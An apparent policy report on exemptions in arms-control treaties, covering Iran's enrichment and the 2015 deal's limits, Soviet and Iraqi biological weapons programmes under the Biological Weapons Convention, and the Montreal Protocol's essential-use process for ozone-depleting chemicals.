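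In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Iran had not accepted the 1992 rule on early notice, so building Natanz without reporting it did not by itself break Iran's safeguards agreement. But Iran had also failed to report other nuclear work that it was required to declare. The IAEA confirmed this in 2003, and its board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005. Goodman adds that the United States concluded the undeclared programme was meant to produce weapons, which would violate Article II of the NPT.

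In 2015 the IAEA judged that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to designing a nuclear explosive until the end of 2003, and had done some further work after that. It found no credible sign of such work after 2009. Iran has always denied seeking a bomb.

Iran's civil programme allowed it to explain its enrichment work as a way to make fuel for power stations. The explanation was plausible but weak, since Iran's only power reactor, at Bushehr, ran on Russian fuel. The civil programme also trained engineers, but the first centrifuge designs and parts came from Khan.

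In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed another enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. The next year Iran began enriching to 20 per cent, saying it needed fuel for a research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes. The reactor does use such fuel, so Iran could cite a small medical need for work that brought it much closer to bomb material.

### The numerical limits of the 2015 deal

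Iran signed a nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The deal did not change Article IV of the NPT but added ceilings for Iran alone. Pandey (2026), in *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the ‘Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy’ Dilemma?*, describes the deal as normalising Iranian enrichment under inspection. In return for the limits below, the other governments lifted most nuclear sanctions.

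| | Limit | Duration | Iran in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | 15 years | up to 60% |
| Stockpile | 300 kg of enriched uranium gas, containing about 203 kg of uranium | 15 years | about 9,040 kg of uranium as gas |
| Centrifuges | 6,104 first-generation machines, of which 5,060 could enrich | 10 years | about 20,000, many of them faster models |
| Fordow | no enrichment | 15 years | enriching to 60% |

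Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol and to redesign the Arak reactor so that it would make less plutonium. American officials said that the limits lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year.

### How much of the work is already done

The effort of enrichment is measurable. Its unit is the separative work unit, or SWU, and a centrifuge can do a certain number of SWU per year. A plant takes in a quantity $F$ of uranium (the feed) and divides it into an enriched product $P$ and a depleted waste $W$. If $x$ is the share of uranium-235 in each, the work required is

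$$\text{SWU} = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F)$$

$$\text{where}\quad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

No uranium disappears in the process, which fixes how much feed the plant needs:

$$F = P\,\frac{x_P - x_W}{x_F - x_W}, \qquad W = F - P$$

The table gives the results for 1 kilogram of 90 per cent uranium, if the waste still contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235.

| Starting material | Feed needed | Work still to do | Share of work already done |
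|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711%) | 218 kg | 193 SWU | 0% |
| 3.67% | 26.6 kg | 69 SWU | 64% |
| 5% | 19.1 kg | 56 SWU | 71% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 18 SWU | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 4.5 SWU | 98% |

Most of the work comes early because enrichment removes uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 uranium-238 atoms for every atom of uranium-235. At 5 per cent enrichment 19 remain, and at 20 per cent 4 remain. Ordinary power-station fuel is therefore more than two-thirds of the way to bomb material, much closer than the percentage suggests.

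The same arithmetic shows why the 2015 deal needed all three of its limits, on enrichment level, stockpile size and centrifuge numbers. The 3.67 per cent enrichment limit alone would have let Iran stockpile uranium with 64 per cent of the work of enriching it to 90 per cent already done. Suppose Iran had used everything the deal allowed to make one significant quantity, which is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or 27.8 kilograms of 90 per cent uranium. Enriching its permitted stockpile further would have yielded 7.6 kilograms and taken about 530 SWU. Making the other 20.2 kilograms from natural uranium would have taken about 3,890 SWU. The 5,060 first-generation centrifuges Iran was allowed do roughly 0.9 SWU each a year, or about 4,550 in total, so the whole task would have taken almost a year.

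If the same plant starts with 42 kilograms of 60 per cent uranium, it needs only 126 SWU and finishes in about ten days.

These are theoretical minimums. A real plant would lose time rearranging its pipework and would probably leave more uranium-235 in the waste. Converting the gas to metal would take further weeks, and building a usable weapon could take months or longer. But inspectors may not be able to find a workshop that assembles a bomb, so their best chance to detect a breakout is during enrichment, which is almost complete once the uranium reaches 60 per cent.

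### From the American withdrawal to the strikes

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although the IAEA had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran kept to them for about another year, then exceeded the stockpile and enrichment limits in July 2019. It resumed enriching uranium to 20 per cent in January 2021, stopped applying the Additional Protocol that February and reached 60 per cent in April. Pandey interprets the increases as both a protest and a negotiating tactic.

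Iran said it wanted uranium enriched to 60 per cent for medical isotopes, but it made far more than it could plausibly use for them. Pandey, citing IAEA estimates, reports that by June 2025 Iran held 440.9 kilograms, enough for about ten significant quantities if enriched further. Yet the NPT sets no maximum level for enrichment under safeguards, and inspectors had measured the material as it accumulated. Iran had broken the temporary limits of the 2015 deal after the United States abandoned it, but 60 per cent enrichment alone did not show that Iran had broken the NPT.

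The case that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement rested on other evidence. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance because, since 2019, it had not fully explained undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. Israel bombed nuclear facilities from 13 to 24 June, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped verification when the strikes started and withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month. The Iranian news site Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026) prints what it presents as the IAEA's account of the finding and these events.

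On the day of the board's vote, Iran also told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing prevented it, and nobody from the IAEA has seen the plant. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that diplomats suspect it is in tunnels under the city, though its exact location is unconfirmed. Early notice of the kind the board requested in 1992 would have let inspectors see the site before the war.

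### Sanctions and the loss of inspections

An unusual clause in the Security Council resolution endorsing the 2015 deal with Iran would restore the old UN sanctions 30 days after a participant complained of serious non-compliance, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, less than two months before it was due to expire, and the sanctions returned in late September. Iran, Russia and China called the step invalid.

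The IAEA had nearly restored inspections in the meantime. According to Tabnak, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on 9 September on procedures for inspecting all declared facilities. Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board adopted another resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium.

A second, longer war began on 28 February 2026, again with American and Israeli strikes. The intense fighting eased in April without a settlement. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station that month but could not enter the other facilities.

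In a report of 13 November 2026, Grossi wrote that the IAEA could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material. The agency lacks evidence about the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent and a further 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. That does not show that Iran has diverted any of it, and in October Grossi had found no sign that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild the bombed plants, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* reports. But nobody outside Iran can say with confidence where the uranium is, so any breakout calculation for late 2026 would rest on guesses about both the material and the surviving centrifuges.

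Iran argues that it doesn't have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. Its deputy foreign minister said in November that inspectors could return to the damaged sites only after the war had ended permanently and the United States had met Iran's conditions. The IAEA holds that nothing allows a state to suspend its safeguards agreement. Grossi has also said that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law.

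Iran's legal argument is weak, because the safeguards agreement has no exception for wartime. Its practical complaint is stronger. Military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months, and Iran says that its attackers used the inspectors' authority as cover. A government that expects an unfavourable report to lead to an attack has a reason to keep inspectors out, whether or not it is hiding weapons work. The Business Times notes that inspectors were visiting Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025. The strikes damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but they also ended these inspections, which had been the best source of information about it.

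### States that enrich or reprocess without building weapons

Japan has done more sensitive nuclear work than Iran without building a bomb. At the end of 2024 it owned about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, mostly stored in Britain and France. The roughly 9 tonnes in Japan amounted to more than 1,000 significant quantities. Japan also enriches uranium and has spent more than three decades building a large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, whose owner has postponed its opening more than two dozen times.

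Japan almost certainly has the technical ability to build a bomb, but it brought its Additional Protocol into force in 1999, publishes its plutonium holdings every year, and has never faced a finding of non-compliance. Its stockpile also shows that a permitted activity can produce far more material than its peaceful purpose uses. Japan separated the plutonium to fuel reactors, especially breeder reactors, which were meant to produce more plutonium than they burned. The breeder programme failed, and Japan's ordinary reactors have used the plutonium only slowly.

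Germany and the Netherlands host Urenco enrichment plants, and Brazil and Argentina have their own, but none of the four has nuclear weapons. Brazil's history is less reassuring than Japan's, because its navy developed centrifuges outside safeguards during the military dictatorship. Brazil and Argentina then gave up their nuclear rivalry and set up a joint inspection agency in 1991. In 2004 Brazil still hid its centrifuges from IAEA inspectors behind panels, citing commercial secrecy. Brazil and the IAEA settled on checks of the uranium going in and out.

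These countries make it hard to argue that enrichment or reprocessing normally leads to a bomb. They are weaker evidence that safeguards kept them peaceful, since most had powerful allies or no serious enemy, and Brazil's civilian government had its own reasons to rein in the military. Safeguards probably helped by letting neighbours verify these governments' existing decisions not to build weapons.

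### The gap for submarine fuel

The NPT forbids nuclear explosives but allows other military uses of nuclear energy, including submarine reactors. The standard safeguards agreement therefore has an exemption that lets a state remove nuclear material from normal safeguards while using it for a military purpose that the treaty doesn't prohibit. The state must tell the IAEA and agree with it on timing and reporting, but this arrangement cannot require the IAEA's approval of the military activity or access to classified information about it.

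A state can thus largely decide for itself whether the clause applies, and the clause covers material that may be suitable for bombs. American and British submarines, for example, run on weapons-grade uranium. A state could claim to need such fuel, enrich the uranium openly, and then withhold it from inspection for years. Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it planned to develop naval reactors.

No government has yet used the exemption, but Australia and Brazil are likely to be the first. Under the AUKUS partnership announced in 2021, Australia is to buy American submarines and later build its own with Britain. It will receive the weapons-grade fuel in sealed reactors and has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, which makes diversion difficult. Brazil wants to enrich its own fuel, though to less than 20 per cent. Both countries have been negotiating special verification arrangements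 with the IAEA.

China has objected strongly to AUKUS, and its concern about precedent holds even if Australia is entirely trustworthy. The terms the IAEA accepts from Australia will be a precedent for the next applicant, which could be South Korea, whose plan to build nuclear-powered submarines President Trump endorsed in October 2025. The exemption dates from the early 1970s, but almost nobody had to consider how to verify it until a state wanted to use it.

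### The 2026 Review Conference

The treaty's members met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, during the dispute over Iran. In a paper submitted beforehand, which Pandey quotes, Iran claimed that the right to peaceful nuclear energy includes "enrichment and reprocessing activities and technologies". It cited the agreed documents of earlier review conferences, including the 2010 conference. The Non-Aligned Movement claimed more cautiously that each member could choose its own fuel policies, in keeping with its treaty obligations.

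The conference was the third in a row to end without adopting a substantive document, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). It therefore neither confirmed nor narrowed the right to enrich.

The negotiators spent much of their effort on whether the text should mention Iran. The first draft noted grave concern about attacks on Iranian facilities. The next version removed Iran's name from that passage and urged members not to attack any facility "devoted to peaceful purposes". It also called on Iran to cooperate fully with inspectors to restore confidence that its programme was peaceful, as the Arms Control Association reports. The United States and Iran disagreed about whether the bombed plants were devoted to peaceful purposes, so the general wording could not settle the argument.

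By the last day, the passage on Iran had shrunk to a single paragraph in brackets, which usually mark text that negotiators have not agreed on. It expressed concern about unresolved non-compliance and added that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", according to hassanelbahtimy's newsletter account *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026). Article II of the NPT already prohibits Iran from doing so. But Iran refused to be singled out, and the United States insisted on naming it, according to Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft to the members.

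The final draft had also kept a section on peaceful uses and a general passage about attacks on peaceful facilities, but neither took effect, according to the UN's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). For most members the practical loss is probably small, because Article IV of the NPT remains in force and nuclear assistance doesn't depend on a conference document. Goodman reports that the IAEA's yearly spending on such assistance rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024. The failure matters more for the disputed technologies. Members will not hold another review conference until 2031, and by then the 2015 deal's limit on Iranian enrichment would have expired even if everyone had kept to it.

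## Biological research and the weapons programmes behind it, 1972 to 2026

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 lets its members keep dangerous germs and toxins for peaceful uses, but unlike the nuclear treaty it has no inspectors, so in practice each government judges whether its own holdings are justified. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside a civilian organisation that made medicines. Members have discussed adding verification since 1991 but had not agreed on any as of early December 2026.

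### The test in Article I and what it leaves out

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological warfare and confined the American programme to defensive research, such as work on immunisation. The Soviet Union at first wanted a single treaty covering both biological and chemical weapons, but accepted a separate biological treaty in March 1971. By August the two governments had submitted identical drafts, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*.

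Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, members promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or keep germs or toxins unless a "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful" purpose justifies both the type and the quantity. The article's second paragraph bans weapons and equipment designed to use these agents for hostile purposes, with no peaceful-use exemption.

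According to Goldblat's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (1997), the negotiators explained two of the three permitted purposes. "Prophylactic" covers medical work such as diagnosis, treatment and immunisation. "Protective" covers masks, filters, detectors and decontamination equipment, but not stocks of germs kept for retaliation or deterrence. The negotiators left "other peaceful purposes" unclear, though Goldblat assumes it includes scientific experiments.

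The text omits most of what an inspector would need:

- A list of agents. Without one, the test also reaches new germs, and in August 2026 the chair of a meeting on the convention mentioned recent reports of new viruses designed with artificial intelligence, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports from Geneva.
- Numerical limits. Members have never agreed how much of an agent a vaccine maker or a defence laboratory may need.
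- Declarations. A member doesn't have to report what agents it holds, or even whether it had weapons when it joined.
- Inspections. The convention has neither inspectors nor an agency to employ them.
- A ban on research. Article I starts with development, and a laboratory can move from research to development without changing its staff or equipment.

Limits in kilograms would also work less well for germs than for plutonium, because germs reproduce. A laboratory with one vial of anthrax bacteria and a large enough fermenter can grow kilograms of them within days.

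An early American case shows that the test in Article I can be too loose to settle whether a quantity of toxin is too much. In 1975 a Senate committee found that CIA officers had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin that they should have destroyed under Nixon's order. That was enough to kill thousands of people, but the toxin was also useful for studying nerves, and the government later gave it to medical researchers.

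A party to the convention that suspects another of breaking it can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. Goldblat points out that a complaint must include evidence few states can collect, and that any permanent member of the Council can veto an investigation. As a permanent member, the Soviet Union could veto an investigation of itself.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet armed forces had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. In the early 1970s the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded the leadership that the country had fallen behind in genetics and molecular biology, and that weapons work could use both. The government then created Biopreparat. Accounts date its founding to 1973 or 1974, after the Soviet Union signed the convention but before it ratified the treaty in 1975.

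Biopreparat officially belonged to the civilian agency for the microbiological industry, and it did make vaccines, antibiotics and other medical products. But army generals ran it, and the Defence Ministry paid for the secret work and set its requirements. An institute at Obolensk, south of Moscow, worked on bacteria such as plague and anthrax, and another at Koltsovo in Siberia worked on viruses, including smallpox. A plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan was to produce anthrax in wartime. It stood beside a factory that made pesticides and other civilian products.

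*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes two layers of cover. Outsiders heard that an institute did civilian biotechnology, while staff with a low security clearance heard that it was secretly working on defence against biological attack. Article I permits both activities, so even a leak from a junior employee might have revealed nothing unlawful.

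The Soviet Union also had a real defensive programme, known as Problem 5, in which a network of anti-plague institutes worked on vaccines and diagnosis. Igor Domaradsky, a plague specialist who worked in both the defensive and offensive programmes, wrote in his memoir *Biowarrior* (2003) that Problem 5 also served as cover for the offensive programme.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), an industrial city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected an accident at Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city, and asked for an explanation in March 1980, during the convention's first review conference. A Swedish proposal for a consultative committee to look into such questions failed at that conference, according to EUNPDC, a European network of disarmament research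 institutes.

The biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues investigated in Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993 and published *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* in the journal Science in 1994. The KGB had taken the hospital records, so they used an official list of the dead, gravestones, pathologists' notes, and interviews with survivors and victims' families. They identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died, then worked out and mapped where each had been during the day in early April.

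Most patients had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the city's southern edge. Beyond the city, sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records from the local airport showed that the wind had blown steadily along this line on Monday, 2 April. Several victims had been in the strip that day but not on the days around it. Bad meat could not have produced this pattern, because people would have carried it home to every part of the city. Two Russian pathologists had also secretly kept tissue from 42 victims, which showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria.

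The study is very strong evidence of an airborne release from a military site. It is weaker evidence of a breach of Article I, because Meselson's team calculated that the cloud could have contained between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores, which a laboratory testing vaccines could have justified holding. The evidence connecting the accident to weapons production comes from the later Russian admissions.

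In 1981 the United States also accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal toxins for use in Laos and Cambodia. According to NTI, two groups of UN experts reached no conclusion. Meselson and other scientists later identified the supposed weapon, a yellow powder on leaves, as bee droppings. The United States was probably wrong in this case, though it had been right in the other, and the convention gave other governments no way to determine which accusation was true.

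### Defectors, documents and failed inspections

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described a programme about ten times larger than Western intelligence had assumed. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and saw large fermenters and chambers for testing aerosols, but their hosts insisted that the work was defensive. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992 and took the name Ken Alibek.

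Many of the best-known figures come from Alibek's memoir and testimony to Congress, and they are hard to check. He was in a position to know about Biopreparat, but less so about the military laboratories, and he was recalling the figures years later. Some evidence doesn't depend on defectors. In May 1990 Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member who oversaw military industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a top-secret memo about the programme. The journalist David Hoffman found it in a former official's papers and described it in *The Dead Hand* (2009).

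| Claim | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union kept an offensive programme after 1975 | Zaikov's memo; Russia's own declaration in 1992 | Firm |
| Anthrax escaped from a military site in 1979 | Maps of victims, wind records, autopsies | Firm |
| Stepnogorsk was built to produce anthrax on an industrial scale | American visitors saw its ten 20,000-litre fermenters | Firm |
| It could make 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months of mobilisation | Alibek | Estimate |
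| Biopreparat employed about 30,000 people at some 40 sites | Alibek | Estimate, plausible in scale |
| The military stored tonnes of smallpox virus | Alibek | Unconfirmed by any published document |

President Boris Yeltsin banned the programme by decree in April 1992. In May he told a Russian newspaper that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. That year Russia also declared to the convention's other members that the offensive programme had continued until March 1992, though it gave little detail.

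The United States, Britain and Russia agreed in September 1992 to inspect one another's sites, beginning with civilian ones. American and British teams went to several Biopreparat institutes in 1993 and 1994. Russian teams then went to American and British sites, including Pfizer pharmaceutical plants, and treated them as suspected weapons factories. Military laboratories were to be next, but the three governments never agreed on the terms, and the visits stopped.

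Biopreparat was fairly cooperative after the Soviet collapse, partly because its institutes needed money. It accepted American funds meant to secure dangerous germs and keep weapons scientists in civilian jobs, and American contractors dismantled the Stepnogorsk plant. But EUNPDC reports that the Defence Ministry refused visits to its own laboratories and blocked research grants to military scientists. No foreign inspector is known to have entered those laboratories since. In compliance reports in the 2020s, the United States has accused Russia of still running an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

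### Did the exemption cause the Soviet programme?

Moscow's weapons work began about 50 years before the convention. Soviet officials also widely assumed that the United States was cheating and that Nixon's renunciation was a trick. A government that believed this would probably have kept its weapons however the convention was worded. Compound 19 in Sverdlovsk supports this view, because it was a closed military site that got little protection from a civilian label.

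The Soviet government founded Biopreparat for weapons work and added civilian production partly to conceal it, so this was not a case of peaceful work gradually turning into weapons work. Biopreparat therefore differs from India's reactor and Japan's whaling programme, where an exempted activity came first or had supporters of its own.

The exemption still helped the programme to grow. Biopreparat's civilian name allowed it to order foreign equipment, build large fermentation plants openly and recruit scientists who would have avoided an army laboratory. The plan to produce anthrax only when war approached depended on these plants, which could stand ready for years without a stockpile. The programme would probably have been smaller and less advanced in genetics without its civilian half.

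The lack of checks seems to have mattered more than the breadth of the exemption, which would have been difficult to narrow because countries need anthrax bacteria to make anthrax vaccine. If the convention had required members to declare large fermenters and explain their use to visitors, the Soviet Union would have had to lie repeatedly about specific buildings, as it did to visitors in 1991. It might still have kept the programme secret. Without such checks, it ran the programme for 14 years after the convention took effect before a senior insider defected.

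### Iraq's animal-feed factory

Iraq began building the Al Hakam plant in the desert southwest of Baghdad in 1988. After the 1991 Gulf War it told UN inspectors that the plant made protein for animal feed, and later also a biological pesticide. It admitted only to a small military germ research programme at another site. Iraq had signed the convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, when the Security Council's ceasefire terms required it to. It was therefore not a full member when it made its weapons, but it claimed the same kind of peaceful purpose that Article I permits for members.

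The inspectors had far stronger powers than any treaty provides, and they still needed four years. They visited Al Hakam repeatedly and found no weapons. The breakthrough came from trade records, obtained largely from supplier countries. In 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient mixture used to grow bacteria. Iraq said the medium was for diagnosing patients, but its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the imports would have lasted almost two centuries. The medium also came in containers of 25 to 100 kilograms, whereas hospitals use small packs because it spoils after opening. About 17 tonnes were missing, and Iraq said looters had taken them.

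On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin at Al Hakam. It denied having loaded them into weapons until the following month, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then declared 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,500 litres of anthrax, and said it had filled bombs and missile warheads with some of both. The inspectors could never fully confirm these figures. The UN destroyed Al Hakam in 1996.

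Iraq admitted producing the agents five weeks before Kamel's better-known defection, under pressure over the discrepancy in its growth medium figures. Goldblat writes that accounting for material, which works for uranium, isn't practicable for biological agents. The Al Hakam case suggests that accounting for the supplies used to make them can work, at least when the gap is as large as 39 tonnes against 200 kilograms. This method requires a declared purpose, records that the suspect does not control, and inspectors with the authority to demand an explanation.

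### How far defensive research can go

A laboratory developing a vaccine or a detector needs to know what an attack would look like, and one way to find out is to build the weapon. On 4 September 2001 the New York Times disclosed three secret American projects that came close to doing this.

In Clear Vision, CIA contractors built and tested a copy of a small Soviet germ bomb. They filled it with harmless material, and it reportedly lacked a fuse. In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency bought ordinary commercial equipment, assembled a small germ factory in Nevada and made a harmless relative of anthrax, to see whether terrorists could do this unnoticed. Jefferson was a plan to recreate a genetically modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described in a published paper, and to test whether the American vaccine protected against it.

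The Bush administration called all three lawful, on the grounds that each responded to a known threat, the quantities were small, and nobody intended to attack anyone. This defence is fairly strong for Jefferson, since testing a vaccine is a prophylactic purpose and would need only a few grams of a strain. Bacchus used no dangerous agent.

Clear Vision is harder to defend, because Article I's permission for peaceful purposes applies to agents and not to weapons. American officials argued that a copy built for tests was not designed "for hostile purposes". But the United States had earlier proposed a broader test. When Switzerland ratified the convention, it reserved the right to decide which equipment counted as a forbidden weapon, and the United States objected that no state could decide this alone. According to Goldblat, the United States argued that the ban covers items whose design shows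 they could have no use except a hostile one, or that were intended to be capable of hostile use. A working copy of a germ bomb would seem to fit that description, so the defence depends on the missing fuse and the purpose of the tests. Government lawyers had disagreed about Clear Vision before the press learned of it.

Critics asked what Washington would have concluded if it had found the same bomb in Iran or Iraq. Washington would almost certainly have called the bomb a violation, and Iraq had described its own early military work on germs as defensive research. Since 1987 members have exchanged voluntary annual reports, called confidence-building measures, and since 1991 these have included national defence programmes and their contractors. The United States left the three projects out of its reports, which made its case worse. Declaring them would have revealed some methods, but it would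 also have given other governments a reason to believe the American explanation.

A defensive programme can also be dangerous without any government cheating. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in autumn 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher at the army's main biodefence laboratory, who died before he could be tried. A National Academies review in 2011 found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

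In 2022 Russia accused the United States of developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories partly funded by the United States. A UN disarmament official told the Security Council that the UN knew of no such programme. Russia got little support at a special meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention's members that September, and in November the Security Council voted down its request for an investigation. An AI agreement that let laboratories build dangerous agents to study them would probably lead to similar accusations.

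### Why the protocol failed in 2001

In 1991 the members asked a group of government experts whether verification was technically possible. The experts reported in 1993, and a special conference in 1994 set up an Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding protocol. In an early draft (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1997), the duty to make declarations and the word "verification" in the protocol's name were both in square brackets because the members had not yet agreed on them.

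By spring 2001 the group's chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had drafted a compromise of about 200 pages. It would have required members to declare their main defence laboratories, high-security laboratories and certain production plants. A new agency would have visited randomly chosen declared sites, and members could have requested an investigation of any suspicious site, declared or not.

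On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the text and any attempt to repair it. It gave three reasons:

- The visits would not catch a cheater, because almost any pharmaceutical plant or brewery could make germs and a violator could clean up first.
- Visitors could learn trade secrets from American drug companies, as well as weaknesses in American defences.
- The protocol could undermine export controls on dual-use equipment.

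The first objection had some evidence behind it. Inspectors in Iraq had visited Al Hakam for years without finding proof, and Tóth's inspectors would have had weaker powers. But supporters expected declarations and visits to make cheating harder and to produce contradictions that someone could follow up, as trade records had in Iraq. They never claimed that visits would reliably find weapons. The American position left the members without these declarations and visits.

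Washington's refusal ended the talks, though other governments had also made agreement difficult. Russia wanted lists and thresholds that could have narrowed the broad test in Article I. Iran, China and several developing countries wanted limits on export controls, especially those of the Australia Group, an informal club of mostly industrialised suppliers. They relied on Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, which promises the "fullest possible exchange" of materials for peaceful purposes, much as Article IV of the nuclear treaty does. By then, the 1993 chemical treaty, whose test is similar but stricter, had declarations and inspectors.

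### The working group, 2022 to 2026

Since 2001 the members have relied mainly on the voluntary annual reports. According to NTI, 48 states reported for 2016, fewer than a third of the members. In December 2022 the members set up a working group to propose ways to strengthen the convention, "including possible legally-binding measures". The group decides by consensus, so any of the nearly 190 members can block its report.

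The Biological Weapons Convention working group missed its target of finishing in 2025 and made only modest progress at a further session in February 2026. By the end of the August session, negotiators had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates how close they were, because every agreed paragraph lapses unless they adopt the whole report. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. Exporting and importing countries were still arguing about trade restrictions, as they had in the 1990s.

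The draft report won't create inspections even if the members adopt it. It would set up one body to review new science and another to promote peaceful cooperation. It would also start a review of the annual reports and set up another working group to continue discussing verification. An earlier version, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), also proposed extra voluntary transparency measures, with the caveat that these "are not a substitute for verification".

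The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the next review conference is due in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to ask privately whether a different forum would work better. CBW Events suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons. That protocol contains no promise about peaceful exchange, so negotiators would not have to balance a cooperation body against a science advice body.

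## Ozone-depleting chemicals: exemptions granted by application, 1987 to 2026

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a government that wants to keep making certain ozone-depleting chemicals after the deadline has to apply, and the other members decide how many tonnes it may have and for which year. Governments used this system to get chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for asthma inhalers. That use fell from about 10,000 tonnes a year in 1997 to about 300 in 2013, and ended around 2016. The treaty also exempts quarantine fumigation and industrial raw materials without an application, and these exemptions are still large.

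The Montreal Protocol's exemption system may not transfer well to weapons, because states valued CFCs for refrigerators, foams and spray cans and did not fear that a rival would secretly stockpile them for war.

### The essential-use test

Article 2 of the Montreal Protocol requires members to stop producing and importing each chemical by a set date, except for uses that the members agree are essential. Developed countries had until 1994 for halons, which are fire-extinguishing gases, and until 1996 for CFCs. Developing countries had until 2010.

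The members agreed on a definition of "essential" in Copenhagen in 1992. Their Decision IV/25 appears in TEAP's *Handbook on Essential Use Nominations* (2005), a guide from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), the expert body that reviews applications. A use qualifies only if

- it is necessary for health or safety, or is "critical for the functioning of society", including cultural and intellectual life;
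- no technically and economically feasible alternative exists that is acceptable for health and the environment.

Even then, the members should allow new production only if the user has taken all economically feasible steps to reduce use and emissions, and only if existing or recycled stocks can't meet the need.

This test does not depend on the applicant's motives. Under the condition about alternatives, a use can stop qualifying once a good substitute reaches the market, even if the text stays the same. "Economically feasible" is the loosest term, because a substitute often costs more at first and a manufacturer can always argue that it costs too much.

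The members applied the test strictly from the start. For 1994 they authorised no new halon, because most users had alternatives and there was enough recycled halon for the rest. By 2005 TEAP had recommended only four kinds of use: inhalers, some cleaning and bonding work on Space Shuttle rocket motors, laboratory work, and one type of halon for firefighting in Russia. It had declined to recommend CFCs for servicing refrigerators and for several other medical sprays.

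### How an application works

A company applies to its own government in the autumn, more than a year before it needs the chemical. If the government agrees, it sends a nomination to the treaty's secretariat by 31 January. The nomination form covers which alternatives the company investigated and why it rejected them, what it has done to reduce emissions, and how much of the chemical it already has in stock. A technical committee of TEAP reviews the nomination and sometimes visits the factory. TEAP publishes its recommendation by 30 April, a working group of governments discusses it in the summer, and all the members decide at their annual meeting in the autumn.

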